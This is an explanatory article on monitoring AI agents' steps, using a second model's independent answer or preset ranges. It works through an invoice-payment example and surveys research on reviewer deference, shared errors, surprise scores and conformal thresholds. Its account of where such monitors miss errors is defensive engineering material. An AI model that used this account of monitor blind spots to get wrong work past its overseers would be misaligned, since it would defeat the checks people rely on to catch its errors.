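# Checking an AI agent's work with a second model or an expected range

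## What the two checks do and how to judge them

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps. In each step, the model writes what to do next, calls a tool (such as a web search, a database query or a program that sends a payment) and gets back the tool's output, which is added to its input for the next step. Here, a step means one unit of work that produces a checkable result, such as a value, a tool call or a changed file. Agents now repair software, operate computers and analyse scientific data this way, often over dozens of steps and with little human oversight, so an error partway through can go unnoticed for a long time.

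Two checks can catch such errors as the agent works. In a comparison check, two or more models do the same step separately, and a difference between their results raises an alarm. In a range check, a result raises an alarm if it, or a number computed from it, falls outside preset limits. Engineers used both ideas decades before language models existed. A comparison check misses an error when the models all give the same wrong answer, and a range check misses any error that stays within the limits.

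### Why an early error spreads

An agent builds each step on the output of earlier ones, and by default nothing in the loop rechecks that output. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 agent runs from software engineering, computer use and science. They had a right-or-wrong label for every step in the first two fields. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

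These rates do not prove that one error causes the next, because a hard task will produce clusters of errors even if no error leads to another. But Rahman and colleagues also had language models sort the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, as one would expect if later steps inherit errors.

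The errors are also often hard to see. In 84.1% of the failed runs from these two fields, the last step was correct taken by itself, so a person who checked only that step would have found nothing wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced failures in multi-agent systems back to their origins. Across 88 runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way in, and the median distance from the fault to the visible failure was 67% of the run. A language model annotated the runs, and the paper reports no human check of its records. The model's choice of origin fell within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the runs, but that label marked the decisive mistake, which need not be the earliest one.

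There is usually a long stretch in which a check could still help. But in about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the failure built up gradually, with no single decisive mistake, so a check on individual steps has less to catch.

### One invoice, two checks

For example, an agent might pay suppliers for an American company. A German supplier sends an invoice for €840.00, which covers €780.00 for a machine part and €60.00 for shipping. The agent reads the invoice, extracts the amount due, converts it to dollars, matches the invoice to the company's purchase order and schedules the payment. At $1.10 to the euro, the right payment is $924.

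German invoices use a comma as the decimal mark, so the total appears as 840,00. Suppose the agent drops the comma during extraction and records €84,000. The conversion step correctly multiplies this to get $92,400, the matching step finds the right order by its number, and the payment step schedules $92,400. The company pays a hundred times what it owes, even though four of the five steps handled their inputs correctly.

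In a comparison check on the extraction step, a second model from a different developer receives the same invoice and instruction, but not the first model's answer. It returns €840. A few lines of ordinary code compare the two amounts, find that they differ and raise an alarm. The second model has to do the step itself, because a model that reads the agent's work and comments on it is a judge, which is a different arrangement.

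For a range check, suppose this supplier's past invoices ran from €400 to €1,500 and the company has set limits of €300 and €2,000. The extracted €84,000 is above the upper limit, so the check raises an alarm. This check needs no second model and almost no computation, but somebody has to choose the limits, from past values or from a rule.

Other errors get past one or both checks. If the second model also drops the comma, the two results agree and the comparison check misses the error. This is a shared error, meaning that two or more models produce the same wrong result on the same step. The range check would still catch it. If the agent instead overlooks the shipping charge and extracts €780, the amount is within the limits, so only the comparison check can catch the error, and only if the second model reads the total correctly. If both models extract €780, both checks miss the error.

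### Where the checks come from

The range check descends from the acceptance test, part of the "recovery block" that Brian Randell introduced in 1975. Randell meant it to cope with design errors left in a program as well as failing hardware (*System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, reprinted as Randell 1978). The program saves its state, runs a first routine and tests the output. If the output fails, the program restores the saved state and tries another routine, until one passes or none remain. The test need not prove the output correct. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith 1983) gives the example of a sorting routine whose test checks only that the items are in order and that their sum has not changed. A routine that turned 5 and 1 into 2 and 4 would pass, much as the €780 does.

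The comparison check comes from N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis developed in 1977 and 1978. Separate teams write programs to one specification, all the programs run on the same input, and a decision routine looks for agreement among the outputs. Avižienis later wrote that this differs from recovery blocks because the search for agreement is generic, while an acceptance test has to be specific to each service. Likewise, in the invoice example, the code that compares two amounts works for any supplier, while the limits of €300 and €2,000 work for only one. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) points out that identical copies of a program with identical inputs offer no protection against a fault in the program, and that even different versions help only to the extent that they fail independently.

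### Detection rate and false alarm rate

A check's detection rate is the share of faulty results it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct results it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a check can catch every fault by flagging everything or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Rahman and colleagues found both tendencies when they asked six language models to judge whether agent runs had gone wrong. Each model either flagged too many good runs or missed too many bad ones.

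Suppose the agent handles 200 invoices in 1,000 steps, and 20 of those steps give a faulty result. A check runs on every step, with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty result | 16 (caught) | 4 (missed) | 20 |
| Correct result | 49 (false alarm) | 931 (rightly passed) | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are real, about 25%. The rest lead someone to inspect a correct result. This happens even though both rates look respectable, because correct steps outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1 and flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. The check is still useful because 0.4% of the results that pass it are faulty, compared with 2% without it.

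In general, if $p$ is the share of faulty results, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

With faults this rare, the false alarm rate $f$ matters more than the detection rate $d$. Raising $d$ to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are real to only 29%, while cutting $f$ to 1% would increase it to 62%.

$p$ also varies from step to step. With the software-engineering figures from Rahman and colleagues, an alarm is real about 33% of the time after a correct step and about 92% of the time after a wrong one, assuming the check's two rates stay the same throughout. An operator seldom knows whether the previous step was wrong, but a second alarm right after another probably deserves more attention than a lone one, unless the check's false alarms also cluster.

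False alarms also add up over a run, so a rate that is tolerable for one step can be too high for a whole task. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 23% of flawless five-step invoice runs would have at least one. For flawless runs of 33 steps, the average length of the computer-use runs in the same collection, the figure would be 82%.

Randell, Lee and Treleaven observed in *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* that people soon notice and repair a flaw that makes a check report non-existent errors, while a flaw that lets errors through doesn't draw attention to itself. An operator can learn what share of alarms are real by going through the alarm log. The detection rate is harder to measure, because someone has to audit results that passed, or plant known errors and count how many the check finds.

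False alarms also do harm. In *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity*, Voas and Kassab quote the US Federal Aviation Administration on aircraft that run dissimilar programs side by side. The FAA's position is that the chance of losing a system function rises with each real error the monitoring detects and with each temporary disturbance that exceeds the comparator's threshold, the size of difference that triggers an alarm. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is a correct payment held up by a false alarm.

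### What can follow an alarm

When an alarm marks a result as suspect, the usual responses are to retry the step, stop the run, switch to a fallback or ask a person.

A retry takes little work and helps if the error was a chance slip, but it helps much less if the same comma causes the error every time. The failed attempt can also do harm if it stays in the text the agent works from. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), inserting invalid actions and their error messages into an agent's history cut its success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length, and removing existing failed turns improved it. A retry should therefore start from a history without the failed attempt. A recovery block does roughly this by restoring the saved state.

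Stopping protects the company's money but leaves the supplier unpaid. A fallback does the step by another, usually simpler method, such as a conventional program that knows the layout of this supplier's invoices. Melliar-Smith suggested earlier releases of the same routine as a plentiful source of fallbacks. The system can also ask a person. In *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, the system accepts a result only when redundant components agree, and an operator can review the rest. The pattern uses identical components rather than different models, and its listed drawbacks are extra running cost and delay. Reviewing also takes the operator's time. In the example above, there were 65 alarms on 200 invoices, nearly one for every three, and most were false.

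Detecting an error also doesn't show how to correct it. When one model returns €84,000 and another €840, the difference does not show which is right. The range check rules out €84,000 without supplying €840. A check may also detect an error only after the step that caused it. If the company's only check is a limit on the dollar amount after conversion, €84,000 becomes $92,400 and exceeds the limit. The agent then repeats the conversion, which was correct, and gets $92,400 again. Randell and colleagues described a detected error as only a symptom of the fault behind it, and noted that many different faults could have produced the same symptom. Finding the faulty step can be hard. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports automated attempts to do this in failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. They succeeded for 8% of faults in the first third of the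 run and 52% in the last third. In two other systems, the success rate hardly depended on where the fault occurred.

Wang and colleagues found that detecting an error does not always lead to correcting it. In 29 of their 95 failed runs, an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem. In 34 runs some response followed, usually a retry or a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the faulty content, though four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it. These figures somewhat overstate the problem because the sample contains only failed runs, and a run in which the response worked would normally have succeeded. In the runs where Rahman and colleagues found a first mistake, the agent still solved the task 30.5% of the time. Software-engineering agents recovered far more often than computer-use agents, which Rahman and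 colleagues attribute to failing tests and error messages that show what to fix.

Restoring the agent to a saved state doesn't fix every failure either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring it to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and the restored agent would have repeated it. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. They point to earlier work in which restored agents repeated actions, including payments. Conventional software guards against this with a key that identifies a repeated request, but an agent's model writes the request anew, so the old key may no longer match. The check on the invoice agent's amount therefore has to come before the fifth step, because a retry after that step can pay the supplier twice.

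## How a second model is run on the same step and compared

To compare two models on the same step, the system freezes the step's inputs and runs each model without showing it the other's answer. It holds back any action with outside effects, puts the results in a common form, compares them and decides what to do next. Each stage affects which errors the comparison can reveal.

### From frozen inputs to a decision

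Freezing means saving exactly what the first model received, including documents and tool outputs, and giving the second model the same. Otherwise their answers can differ even when neither model has made an error. If one looks up the exchange rate at 10:00 and the other at 10:05, two correct conversions may come out a few cents apart. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of teaching slides on coding agents, recommends saving a copy of the instruction and a full record of the code change before a second model reviews the change. Read-only access to the code is not enough, because the files can change in the meantime.

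The check can't find errors in the frozen inputs. Suppose the operator checks only the conversion step of the invoice agent. The frozen input is already wrong at €84,000, so both models multiply it by 1.10, agree on $92,400 and pass the error on. To catch the dropped comma, the operator has to freeze the invoice itself and have both models extract the amount. Both models should also get the original document, because if one scanning program converts it to text for both, any scanning errors will appear in both inputs.

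A second model with file access may find the first model's answer on disk, so leaving the answer out of the prompt isn't enough to hide it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and had models search for them. One model, GPT-5.4, ran in a tool that can read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. GPT-5.4's findings never mentioned the answer files, but Song could not rule out that it had access to them.

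Both models can safely read an invoice, but if both pay it, it is paid twice. They should therefore have read-only tools and return the payment as a proposal, which the system executes once, after the comparison. If a step includes both making the payment and reading the bank's confirmation, the operator has to split it into two steps after the payment, because the second model has no confirmation to read.

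The common form might be an amount with two digits after a decimal point, plus a currency code. Converting results to this form can introduce errors. If both models correctly copy "840,00" from the invoice and a formatting routine deletes the comma, both results become 84000 and the check passes.

The system also has to allow for a missing second result. In Song's experiment, 14 of 540 calls to outside models timed out, crashed or returned unreadable output, and the original scoring treated them as reviews that had found nothing. A live system that did this would record unchecked steps as checked. The process in the UT Austin slides similarly allows for unresolved disputes. It limits the number of review rounds, and a person decides if a serious objection remains after the last one.

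### A separate run or a review

In many systems, the second model instead reviews the first one's answer and approves or corrects it. The reviewer can follow the reasoning and find the line where an error occurred, such as a dropped comma. It can also save money if it returns only a short verdict or avoids repeating a long search. But its judgement is not independent of the answer it reads.

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, measured this effect on 48 pairs drawn from 12 open-weight models. Each model worked alone to answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning, then reviewed its partner's answers. When the reviewer had answered a question correctly and its partner had not, the reviewer's final answer was right only 40% of the time if it was the stronger of the pair and 17% if it was the weaker. In most of the cases where the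 reviewer lost its correct answer, it switched to its partner's wrong one. Reviewers shown their own earlier answers instead kept over 90% of the correct ones, so reviewing an answer doesn't by itself explain the loss.

A second model flags fewer real errors when it sees the first model's answer before giving its own. The stronger models gave the same answer as their partners on 41.8% of questions when they worked alone and on 57.7% after reading the partner's answer, which removed more than a quarter of the disagreements. These models had at most 72 billion parameters and mostly ran with extended reasoning switched off. With it switched on, one model still seemed to follow a stronger partner, but not a weaker one, in a mathematics test.

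A reviewing model can also break correct work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed each other's programs on 116 tasks without running the code. Claude's review fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke 5. GPT-5.5's review fixed 3 of Claude's programs and broke 13, so Claude's programs did better without it.

A model's own accuracy is a poor guide to how well it reviews another model's answers. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two models that had each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly alone. When they reviewed a third model's answers, one corrected 98 wrong answers but made 122 correct ones wrong, while the other corrected 93 and made 66 wrong. The paper also studied 48 reports on electricity forecasts, where two procedures, at least one of which reviewed the draft, gave the same answer on 43. Each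 procedure was right on only eight of the 48, so at least 35 of the 43 shared answers were wrong.

One remedy is to make the reviewer commit to its own answer and accept the other model's only if the two match. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school mathematics, using wrong answers that training had made more convincing. A reviewer told to recompute the solution accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, while one that committed to an answer first accepted 1.2%. Zhou also derived an upper limit on false acceptance when the reviewer's answer is independent, which is the reviewer's own error rate on those problems, about 7% here. The limit holds because such a reviewer accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. It also applies when a second model runs the step separately and the two answers are compared exactly.

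Zhang and Shrestha got a less encouraging result when they asked reviewers to commit to an answer with the partner's solution already in the prompt. The reviewers kept 55% of their right answers, compared with 61% under the ordinary review prompt. Many of the answers they committed to were the partner's, and in mathematics they often skipped the commitment. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, but a separate call that leaves out the other answer avoids the problem. When Zhou tested such a call, the rate of false acceptance was again about 1%.

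A reviewer that answers first also judges the work against its own mistakes, as Gozel (2026) points out in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*. A reviewer that drops the comma would reject €840 and accept €84,000. Gozel found that none of 24 ready-made judge configurations in widely used evaluation software required the model to answer first.

### Reviewers from the same family or another

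A model family is a set of models from one developer with related training and design. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, counting versions before and after final training as separate families. The researchers estimated how much accuracy would improve if the first model kept trying until a reviewing model approved its answer. The estimated improvement was largest when the reviewer came from another family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model reviewed itself.

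Within a smaller set of 12 models, reviewers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the ones they reviewed. This held even between model families, so choosing a reviewer from a different developer does not guarantee a useful difference. Review helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

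Song's experiment gives some support for mixing models. A review by the model that wrote the material, run in a fresh session, and a review by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two GPT-5.4 reviews came close to the mixed pair, with no statistically significant difference between them, so GPT-5.4's ability may explain the gain as well as its independence does. Song also couldn't check the original model's review records against its raw output.

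Hiding the original request from the reviewer, another way to make it more independent, made little difference. The combined score for finding errors and avoiding false reports fell by 0.2 points for GPT-5.4 and rose by 2.2 and 3.0 points for two Gemini models. Song did not test these changes for significance.

### Ways to compare two results

Exact match raises an alarm at any difference between the two outputs. This suits an amount in a fixed format, but it produces a false alarm if one model returns "840.00" and the other "€840". Exact match is useless for longer outputs. On the 832 programming tasks in Zhang and Shrestha's experiment, the reviewers' own programs were never identical to their partners'.

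Exact match can miss errors when there are few possible answers. If both models answer only yes or no to whether the invoice matches the order, they will agree whenever both are wrong. Asking for the amount as well helps, because two wrong amounts can differ.

A tool call has named fields, and ordinary code can compare them one by one, with a separate rule for each. For a payment, the account, currency and amount might have to match, while the code ignores the free-text note. But if the supplier uses that note to match payments to invoices, the code will miss a wrong invoice number. This method also raises a false alarm if one model proposes a single payment of $924 and the other splits it into $858 for the part and $66 for shipping.

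Calculated numbers need a tolerance. If one model uses a slightly different exchange rate, $924.00 and $924.08 should probably count as a match. But a 10% tolerance would also match €840 with €780, which leaves out the shipping charge, because that charge is only about 7% of the total. The extraction step needs no tolerance, since both models read the same printed amount.

For free text, another model can judge whether two versions mean the same thing. In a message to a supplier, one version might say "We will pay €840 including shipping" and the other "We will pay €840 plus shipping". They share nearly every word but commit the buyer to different amounts, and a judge that relied on similar wording would wrongly match them. The judge's own errors also add to those of the check.

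Fixed rules for comparing text can fail too. Song's program matched each finding to a planted error by line number, error type and shared keywords. A matching line number alone was enough for credit, even if the finding described a different problem. The keywords came from Korean text, but 20 of the original model's first 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors that model found.

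The system can also apply each proposed action to a separate copy of the company's accounts and compare the results. The single payment and the two smaller ones leave the same balance, so this avoids the false alarm. But each copy shows only what the accounts record, so if one model uses the supplier's old bank account, both copies may show the invoice as paid even though one payment would go to the wrong place. The code also has to ignore timestamps and transaction numbers, which differ every time.

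### When two correct results differ

Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for payments of $1,000 or more, and an invoice for €909.09 arrives. At $1.10 to the euro, this comes to $999.999. One program rounds to the nearest cent, gets $1,000.00 and sends the invoice for approval. Another keeps the third decimal, stays below the limit and pays. The amounts differ by only a tenth of a cent, but a check that compares actions flags a mismatch, even though each program calculates correctly to its own precision.

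Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that separately written programs cannot be guaranteed to produce consistent results when they make decisions by comparing numbers calculated with limited precision.

A safety margin doesn't solve the problem, because it only moves the cut-off. If both programs treat $999.99 and above as $1,000, two calculations that give $999.989 and $999.991 fall on opposite sides of the new cut-off. For the invoice agent, it is better to compare the amounts first, within a tolerance, and then apply the approval rule once to a single agreed amount. This works only if the models return the amount as well as the decision. A step with several cut-offs, such as a series of discounts by order size, would need a comparison before each one.

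Other steps have several correct answers even when no rounding is involved. If the invoice is payable within 30 days, one model may choose to pay it on the 12th and another on the 14th. In *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, Pullum describes the lack of ways to handle multiple correct results as one factor limiting the practical use of N-version programming.

A more specific instruction can leave only one correct answer, for example by requiring payment on the last working day before the deadline. Where several answers must remain possible, code can test each result against the rules of the task. Lu and colleagues graded Sudoku this way, accepting any solution that satisfied the rules. This is an acceptance test like the one in a recovery block, so somebody has to write it for each kind of step.

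### Scoring surprise instead of repeating the step

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheaper variant in which the second model writes nothing. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and the system records the probability it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in that answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the surprise score, called cross-model perplexity, is

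$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the second model's probability for token $t$, given the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. This is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give a score of about 1.2. If the last probability falls to 0.01, the score rises to about 5.2. The operator sets a threshold above which the score raises an alarm.

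The same reading also gives a second score, cross-model entropy, which is the second model's average uncertainty across all positions, regardless of which token the first model wrote at each one.

Gorbett and Jana used AUROC to measure how well each score separates wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also tested plain disagreement, where the second model produces its own answer and code compares the two. The table shows averages over pairs in which the second model's accuracy was more than five percentage points higher.

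| Test | Surprise | Uncertainty | Plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 0.749 | 0.628 | 0.756 |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 0.679 | 0.759 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA without a source text | 0.761 | 0.737 | 0.789 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.898 |

On multiple-choice questions, surprise did almost as well as a separate run, but in mathematics it did much worse. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the second model reads the first model's working before the final number, so a wrong line may make the wrong result look likely.

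The surprise score can also rise because of wording. If the second model gives a high probability to "€840.00", it may give a low one to "EUR 840", although both are right. The score fails when both models lack the same knowledge. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on TriviaQA, surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty reached 0.847. An operator also needs access to the second model's token probabilities.

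### Two models, three models and the cost

Comparing two models' results can reveal an error, but choosing between them takes more information. Zhang and Shrestha trained a small program for each pair of models to pick the answer more likely to be right, using features such as length and token probabilities. The program's picks were 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the stronger model alone, about 15% of the gain from perfect choices. Training it required questions with known answers. A simple rule that needed no training, picking the answer with the higher average token log-probability, was 3.7 points less accurate than the stronger model alone.

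A third model allows a majority vote. If the outputs differ, the system usually assumes that the majority is correct, as Knight and Leveson describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. If one model returns €84,000 and the other two return €840, the agent pays the right amount. But if two of the three models drop the comma, the agent pays €84,000, even though the disagreement could have alerted a person. If all three answers differ, there is no majority.

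A third model needs to run only when the first two disagree, because two matching answers are already a majority of three. If the first two disagree on 5% of steps, the average is 2.05 calls per step. Some agents keep collecting answers until one leads by a set number of votes.

Having a second model answer separately can use less compute than having it review the first model's answer. Zhang and Shrestha estimated compute by multiplying each model's size by the number of tokens it read and wrote. Two separate answers used 1.9 times as much as the stronger model alone, while reviews used 2.6 to 2.8 times as much, because the reviewer read the whole first answer and then wrote nearly as much as it would have alone. When they counted written tokens four times as heavily, the figure for reviews fell to 2.0–2.2 times.

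Xiang and colleagues recorded the cost in dollars and seconds.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 91.4% | $0.226 | 86.2 s |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 71.6% | $0.190 | 38.5 s |
| GPT-5.5 reviews Claude | 82.8% | $0.382 | 118.0 s |
| Claude reviews GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | $0.443 | 112.4 s |

Based on these figures, running both models separately would cost about $0.42 per task, which is between the costs of the two review arrangements. Separate runs can happen at the same time, so the wait would only be as long as the slower model takes, about 86 seconds or slightly more, but a review can't start until the first answer is finished.

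An agent doesn't need a second model on every step. If each step of the invoice task takes one call, checking only the extraction step raises the total from five calls to six. The agent can convert the amount and match the order while the second model reads the invoice, as long as it waits for the comparison before paying.

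## How expected ranges are set

So far the invoice agent has had one range check, with limits of €300 and €2,000 on a supplier's invoices. An operator can also set limits on the exchange rate, the form of an answer or the length of a run. Tightening any of these limits catches more errors but also delays more correct payments.

### Kinds of limit

Fixed limits come from law, physics or company policy. Goods can't arrive before they leave the factory, the tax rate on an invoice must be one the law allows, and the company might forbid any payment above $50,000. These limits need no past data and rarely raise false alarms if the rule behind them is right, but they tend to be wide. The $50,000 limit would stop the $92,400 payment and still allow one of $9,240, which is ten times too much.

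Statistical limits come from past results. A common choice is the average plus or minus three standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the average). If a supplier's invoices average €900 with a standard deviation of €250, the limits are €150 and €1,650. A single bad record can make the limits far too wide. If 19 of 20 past amounts are close to €900 and the other was mistakenly recorded as €84,000, the upper limit rises to about €60,000.

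A limit on change compares a value with the one before it. Suppose yesterday's exchange rate was $1.10 to the euro and the operator allows a daily change of 3%. If a tool returns euros per dollar by mistake, the rate appears to fall to 0.91, a drop of 17%, and the check raises an alarm. A fixed range covering the euro's whole history would accept 0.91, because the euro traded below that in 2000. But a limit on change misses a rate that has stopped updating. If a wrong value gets through and becomes the new baseline, the check also raises an alarm when the correct value returns.

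Some limits are relations that must hold between results. The lines of the German invoice, €780 and €60, must sum to the total. If the agent records both lines correctly but gives €780 as the total, this check catches the error that the range of €300 to €2,000 missed. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guan and Liu, 2026) gives similar examples from online orders, such as a subtotal that must equal unit price times quantity. A relation can still hold when every figure is wrong. If the agent drops the decimal comma from all three amounts, it records lines of €78,000 and €6,000, which sum to the recorded total of €84,000.

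An operator can also limit the form of an answer. A German bank account number in the international format has 22 characters, including two check digits calculated from the rest, so checking the length and those digits catches most copying errors. Requiring two digits after the decimal point would catch "84000", though not "84000.00". For text, an operator can cap the length, and some agent systems discard answers that are too long.

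Other limits apply to a whole run. An invoice normally takes five steps, so the operator might stop the agent after 15 steps or $1 of model use, and cap its total payments for the day. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on similar measurements, such as tool calls, duration and token counts. These measurements can all be normal even when the agent pays the wrong amount.

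### The conformal rule

Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that ranks new cases against old ones, offers a way to set a threshold for a chosen false alarm rate. The operator collects $n$ past results known to be correct and gives each a score that is higher the more unusual the result is. For this supplier, the score could be the distance from €900, provided that the €900 comes from other invoices than the $n$ being ranked. If $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false alarm rate, the threshold is the score with rank

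$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. A new result raises an alarm if its score is above the threshold.

With 199 past results and an $\alpha$ of 5%, $k$ is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score. If that score is €560, the limits are €340 and €1,460.

This works if the old and new results are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The score of a new correct result is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places when ranked with the 199 old ones. It exceeds the threshold only in the top 10 places, so the false alarm rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%. Tied scores can only lower that rate. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

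The rule needs at least 19 past results for an $\alpha$ of 5%, and at least 99 for 1%. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so no result could raise an alarm. An operator with only a dozen invoices from each supplier could pool them across suppliers by scoring each amount relative to that supplier's usual amount, if suppliers vary around their usual amounts in similar ways.

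The 5% is also an average over all the sets of past results an operator might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how the false alarm rate varies from one set to another. With 199 past results, an operator's long-run rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 190. Its average is 5%, but about one operator in ten would have a rate below 3% or above 8%. The relative spread is larger when the target is lower. With a target of 1%, a true rate above 1.5% is quite possible even with 1,600 past results.

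### How the rule performs on model ratings

The score can also be a language model's rating of how suspicious something looks. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 7,991 emails, about half of them phishing or spam, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. It compared the conformal rule with a threshold tuned in the usual way on a separate set of emails.

| Source of the ratings | Different ratings given | Ordinary threshold: false alarms | Ordinary threshold: detection | Conformal rule: false alarms | Conformal rule: detection |
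|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The rule kept false alarms below the target every time, but it missed many bad emails when GPT-4o did the rating. Bista and colleagues trace the problem to coarse ratings. With only ten possible values, the threshold can't move in small steps, and moving it by one value lets through a large group of bad emails. Averaging three GPT-4o ratings, sampled with some randomness, gave finer values and raised detection to 73.2%, with false alarms at 0.5%. The conformal rule only picks a threshold on the existing scale, so it doesn't make the ratings any better at separating good emails from bad ones.

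It also depends on the past results being correct. Suppose 10 of the 199 are unnoticed errors with the highest scores. The 190th smallest score is then the smallest of those errors' scores, so a new error with that score passes. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) found across nine datasets that unnoticed errors usually made the check too lenient and lowered its detection rate.

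Before setting the range, Bashari and colleagues have a person check a limited number of the highest scores, for example 50, and remove only the confirmed errors. Deleting all the highest scores would also remove some correct but unusual results, which would make the range too narrow and push false alarms above the target. In their experiments, removing only confirmed errors raised the detection rate while keeping false alarms under control.

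### What a miss and a false alarm cost

The operator chooses $\alpha$ in the conformal rule, and the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps with 20 faulty results, the operator might have to choose between two thresholds.

| | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range (70% detection, 1% false alarms) | 14 | 6 | about 10 |
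| Narrow range (90% detection, 10% false alarms) | 18 | 2 | 98 |

The narrow range catches four more errors and raises 88 more false alarms, or 22 for each extra error caught. It is worth using if a missed error costs more than 22 times as much as a false alarm, which is $110 if each review costs $5. Overlooking a €60 shipping charge costs less than that and paying $92,400 costs far more, so the operator might want narrow limits only for large payments.

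The trade-off between false alarms and errors caught can be much better or worse than this. Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* for sets of data checks written by language models. On a table of tax records, accepting up to six false alarms raised the share of faulty rows caught to 99.6%, an increase of about 70 percentage points. On flight records, accepting 6.7% more false alarms increased detection by only 9%. To find out which case applies, an operator has to try several thresholds on results with known errors.

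A threshold chosen without considering the consequences of missed faults and false alarms can be impractical. Solomon and colleagues chose their threshold to maximise F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, on data in which half the runs were faulty. Their combined detector caught 76.8% of faulty runs on average and flagged 26.7% of good ones. If only 2% of runs were faulty, about one alarm in 18 would be real. The system also uses a language model to review the alarms, which removed roughly 60% of the false ones, but most alarms would still be false at the 2% fault rate.

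One check can have several thresholds with different consequences. Bista and colleagues turn each email's score into a p-value by adding one to the number of past scores at least as high, then dividing by $n+1$, where $n$ is the total number of past scores. An email with a p-value above 0.10 passes, one between 0.01 and 0.10 goes to an analyst, and one between 0.005 and 0.01 goes to a specialist. The system blocks anything lower, but a person can reverse the block. For payments, a p-value in the lowest range might put the money on hold, while a milder alarm might have a second model check the same step.

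An operator who checks invoices in batches can instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch from smallest to largest and finds the last position $i$ at which the p-value is at most $iq/m$, where $q$ is the acceptable share. It flags every invoice up to that position. The p-values all depend on the same past results, a complication that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats at length. Bates and colleagues proved that, even so, the share of alarms that are false is at most $q$ on average.

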